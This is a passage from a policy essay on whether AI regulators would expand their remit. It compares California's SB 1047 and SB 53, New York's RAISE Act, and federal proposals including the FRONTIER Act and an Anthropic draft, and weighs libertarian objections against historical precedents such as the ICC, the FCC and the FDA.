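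Many of the bill's opponents also wanted to regulate uses instead of models. Engine asked for rules on "problematic outputs or high-risk applications", and a16z's Midha asked for rules on specific high-risk applications and malicious users. Such rules could cover far more businesses than a law for companies that spend $100 million on a model. Mowshowitz objected in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state could not enforce limits on use once developers had built unsafe systems.

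Newsom's veto message is limited evidence of his views, though. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which, like the bill he vetoed, concentrates on the largest models and has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Who holds the power in later laws

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine by regulation which developers the law covered. The legislature removed this power to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Instead, the Department of Technology will review the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the legislature, but it cannot put them into effect itself. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may issue regulations recognizing certain federal rules, but this does not let it redefine who is covered.

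SB 53 also has no open-ended category of harm. A catastrophic risk must involve weapons assistance, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, and it must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

SB 53 protects startups less than SB 1047 would have in one respect. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, regardless of what the training cost. If the price of that much computing fell to $10 million, a tenth of SB 1047's $100 million threshold, a startup that spent $10 million on training could have to meet these lighter duties. Midha's prediction about fixed compute thresholds therefore fits this part of SB 53 better than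 it fit SB 1047, the bill he was criticizing.

New York has gone further toward a dedicated regulator. Its RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, puts an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers, in charge of overseeing frontier developers. If that office can make rules only about reporting and procedure, only legislators will be able to change coverage, as in California. If it can also redefine which developers are covered, it will have the power that California's legislators removed from SB 53.

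## Does the same objection apply to a federal AI agency?

Libertarians were arguing against a federal AI regulator months before California's bill existed. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licensing powerful AI systems and creating a federal body to issue the licences. Some advocates wanted an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before companies may sell them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Neil Chilson argued against these proposals in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing* (2023).

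Ball assumed that the office would start out narrow and argued that its staff would look for more to do. Thierer and Chilson doubted that an AI agency could be narrow even at the start.

### The libertarian case

They reasoned that Congress creates specialized agencies to collect expertise it lacks. AI experts share a core of technical knowledge, but it isn't enough to decide how safe a driverless car should be or which tools the police may use. Dozens of other agencies already employ people who can judge such questions. An agency with authority over every use of AI would have to duplicate them all, and would become "a shadow legislator that would replace Congress".

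This is a good argument against an agency for all of AI. It is weaker against a body that deals only with catastrophic risks from a few developers, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon is specialized work. The argument also gives no reason to expect that a narrow body would expand its mission, but it does suggest why expansion would be hard to stop. The same models serve every industry, so an official who looks beyond catastrophic risks has no obvious next limit.

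Thierer and Chilson also expected incumbents to capture the agency. They noted that senators had warmly received OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when he asked for regulation, and argued that established companies gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs. They wrote that the risk is highest when an agency regulates a single industry, because the agency and the industry both want to avoid disruption.

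The objection about capture applies more strongly to a frontier regulator than to an economy-wide one, which has no single industry to capture it. So the two objections apply most strongly to different agencies. Capture could still widen a frontier regulator's coverage if the largest developers persuaded it to put smaller competitors under the same rules.

They also claimed that the government already has enough agencies. They counted more than 430 federal departments, and pointed out that regulators of cars, medicines and consumer products can already order recalls, while the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive business practices. Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2025 that existing consumer protection and discrimination law applies to AI. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise wanted Congress to check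 existing rules first and respond narrowly to specific problems. She thought many supposed AI questions were really older disputes about speech, privacy and children's safety online.

Existing law covers many harms from AI products in ordinary use, but recalling a product does little good after someone has released a pathogen. Thierer and Chilson allowed for new rules where existing agencies and industry norms fail to deal with a high risk, but wanted Congress to strengthen an existing agency before creating another. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) also accepted that some uses, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, might need restrictions in advance.

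### What happened to earlier regulators

Thierer's favorite precedent is the federal government's approach to the internet and software. The libertarian magazine Reason quoted a passage in which he argued that the United States needs no "Department of AI" because it had no "Federal Internet Agency or National Software Bureau". In testimony that the R Street Institute published in March 2024, he credited the internet's success to lawmakers who had rejected the regulatory models of the analog era. The regulators of that era have a mixed record.

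Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railroads. Senator Elizabeth Warren held it up as a model for regulating technology companies, but *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation* (Boehm, 2024) treated its century of existence as a warning. In 1935 Congress extended the commission's authority to interstate trucking, with the support of railroads, which were losing freight to trucks. This is the closest historical match to Ball's schooling example, because an industry threatened by a new technology wanted that technology regulated, and an existing regulator got the job. The case shows both capture and a wider remit, but Congress voted for the expansion.

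The Federal Communications Commission is an example of mission creep in the strict sense, because it widened its own authority. The 1934 law that created it covered telephones and broadcasting and did not mention cable television, but the commission began regulating cable in the 1960s, largely to protect local broadcasters, and the Supreme Court allowed it in 1968. Jamison, in *Disbanding the Federal Communications Commission*, also argues that as the commission's original purpose faded, it increasingly served whichever party was in power. An AI regulator would now find it harder to stretch a statute as the commission did, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

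The Food and Drug Administration tried something similar with less success. It claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that its statute did not grant that authority. The agency gained it only when Congress passed a new law in 2009.

Thierer's study of existential risk gives other examples, quoting the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. If Hall is right, those cases show that strict rules can stop engineers from learning by trial and error, but they aren't examples of mission creep. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still regulates nuclear power and nuclear materials, and nanotechnology never had its own federal regulator.

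### An existing agency stretches its powers

The most relevant precedent came after most of these arguments, in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), export control law had never been used this way before, because it had governed transfers of sensitive technology and not the use of a model. Anthropic responded by blocking the models for everyone. The Cato Institute objected that the administration had in effect shut down major AI models without a public explanation.

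This weakens the claim that relying on existing agencies is the safer course. An old department applied an old law to something new, faster than Congress could have set up an AI agency. A libertarian could fairly answer that it also shows what officials do with any power over AI models. LawAI, a research group, concluded that the government had abruptly created a de facto licensing regime and that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made a similar charge about a nominally voluntary, unpublished framework for frontier models that the administration reportedly completed in August.

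### How far the federal proposals reach

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for AI legislation in September 2023 that, as Reason noted, called for a new regulatory agency, licensing and more liability for developers. The agency's remit would have been broad from the start. Developers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4 would have had to register, and so would companies with models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The agency would also have reported on AI's economic effects, including those on jobs. If it had later taken an interest in AI tutors and teachers' jobs, as Ball feared the Division would, it would have stayed largely within its original purpose.

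In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as Reason (2025) reported. Another Reason article complained that developers would have to submit frontier models to the Energy Department "for potential nationalization" before releasing them commercially. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its evaluation program would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it. No version of SB 1047 placed such a limit on the Division or the Board. An agency can still widen its work before its expiry date, but legislators must then review how it has changed.

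The leading bill of 2026, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act*, came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would put a new Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department. Anthropic circulated a competing draft that autumn, which also relied on Commerce but gave it much less to do.

| Proposal | Body | Main powers | Limits on its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
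| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | New independent agency | Licences for developers; audits | No numerical thresholds or expiry date |
| Blumenthal–Hawley evaluation bill, 2025 | Energy Department | Evaluation of models before release | Models above 10^26 operations; program lapses after seven years unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Commerce Department, with a new Under Secretary | Minimum rules for developers' safety frameworks; licences for private assessors; emergency orders against models | Closed definition of catastrophic risk; thresholds can only rise; orders lapse; court review; no expiry date |
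| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Commerce Department | Registration of private evaluators; requests for court orders to block models | Closed list of risks; court decides without deference; no power to set safety standards |

Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026. The 2023 framework remained an outline. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. That bill and the 2025 bill will expire unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027. After criticism in October, Anthropic promised to revise its draft.

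A fifth proposal, a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, never found a sponsor in Congress. Cato's Will Duffield called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's permission to speak or publish. This objection would apply even if the licensing agency never widened its remit. Mowshowitz, who went through the bill in *RTFB*, treated the remark as typical of Cato. He wanted critics who could distinguish a constitutionally doubtful bill from a hopeless one.

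### The FRONTIER Act's limits

The FRONTIER Act has a stronger safeguard against wider coverage than SB 1047 had. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and AI spending, but not lower them, so a regulator under pressure from large developers couldn't extend the rules to their smaller rivals. Anthropic asked California for such a rule in 2024 and didn't get it.

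Coverage could still grow without any official acting. The heaviest duties would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A middle tier would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over the same period. But any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model and notify Commerce of serious safety incidents, regardless of what the training cost. As with SB 53's lighter duties, cheaper computing could bring startups into this tier unless the Under Secretary raises the compute threshold.

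The officials would have considerable power over the companies already covered. The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, review them every year, license the private organizations that assess the largest developers, and order extra assessments at any time for certain purposes, such as monitoring a significant change in risk. California's final bill offered less power, since it only required developers to consider the state's guidance on preventing harm. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, calls the federal rulemaking authority "narrow". Its subject is narrow, but the officials would have considerable power within it.

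The bill's subject is narrow because it defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same terms as SB 53, with the same minimum scale of harm and no open-ended category. A rule about school curricula or lost jobs would have no basis in the bill.

Assessors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill gives them more discretion here because it doesn't limit which benefits count. An official who disliked AI tutors could value their benefits at close to nothing, but would still need a catastrophic risk to weigh against them.

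Political pressure could do the most damage through the emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use by finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it until the Secretary issued a final order. In the meantime, the developer could ask the department for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it without limit by making a new finding each time. A developer planning to launch a product next week might make major concessions to avoid the first 45 days.

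The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out a repeat of the June 2026 export order if the government gave catastrophic risk as a substantial reason, but it might not if the government gave another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign rivals.

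*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the act gives the new office many duties and discretionary powers but establishes it in only one line, in the definitions. That line provides only for the Secretary to appoint the Under Secretary. It doesn't specify whether the Under Secretary could take on other AI work, and a Secretary who wanted to combine the jobs would probably try.

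The bill had become narrower since the sponsors' June draft, which ran to 269 pages and also covered energy, labor and education. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that they dropped the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and limited the override of state law to three specific functions. The June draft would also have given Commerce's AI testing center $100 million a year, according to the IAPP's *A view from DC*. Three months before that draft, the White House had told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". An Under Secretary inside an existing department complies with the wording of that instruction, though perhaps not with its intent.

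### A regulator that has to ask a judge

Anthropic's draft does more to prevent expansion. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

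The Commerce Department could not block a model on its own. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe. An office with such limited powers would have little ability to expand into broader AI regulation.

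Hashim complains that the regulator would also have little power to protect anyone. Evaluators could certify themselves, and critics expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits. Because the draft also overrides state laws on frontier AI, stronger rules would need a new act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, argued that a law that displaces state safety rules should at least create a federal regime that can evolve. Anthropic's draft gives up the regulator's freedom to adapt its rules, which also prevents the regulator from abusing that freedom.

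### What the backers answered

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answered the worry about overreach by pointing to the companies the bill covers. Jay Obernolte said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In a press release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, called it "a targeted bill". The office also argued in the release that tying coverage to large AI investments would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

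Wiener gave the same answer in California. It addresses the startups' fear but not Ball's, which was about what officials would do to companies already covered. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, came closer to answering Ball by stressing that the Secretary could suspend a model only over an imminent catastrophic risk.

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 outline addressed the worry about capture with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff. It set no limit on expansion, which is unsurprising given the agency's broad purpose. Their 2025 bill addressed expansion more practically by including an expiry date. Anthropic told Politico only that its draft contained "sensible policies", though the draft's court requirement also addresses the objection.

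### The case for a broad remit

Some supporters of regulation think the narrow designs are a mistake. In 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed that an international agency focus on existential risk and leave other issues to individual countries. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* objects that this separates imagined future disasters from harms that AI systems already cause. In safety engineering, harms compound, so if today's systems are the foundations of more dangerous ones, a regulator has to deal with their present failures to prevent later ones. On this view, a catastrophe regulator that began to examine biased or unreliable products would be doing its job better.

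The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, also wants regulators to have more power. It argues that fines have become a minor business expense for the largest companies, and that the Food and Drug Administration is effective because it controls whether a drug reaches the market. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes a regime that would require a licence for every frontier model. A licensing body would have broad power, but it could still consider only catastrophic risks.

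If Congress openly gave an agency a broad remit, its later work on bias or jobs would not be mission creep. But its supporters could no longer answer critics by pointing to narrow definitions, and Thierer and Chilson's question about expertise would apply in full. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues found little consensus on which harms AI regulation can and should address. An agency responsible for all of these harms would therefore have to set many of its priorities itself.
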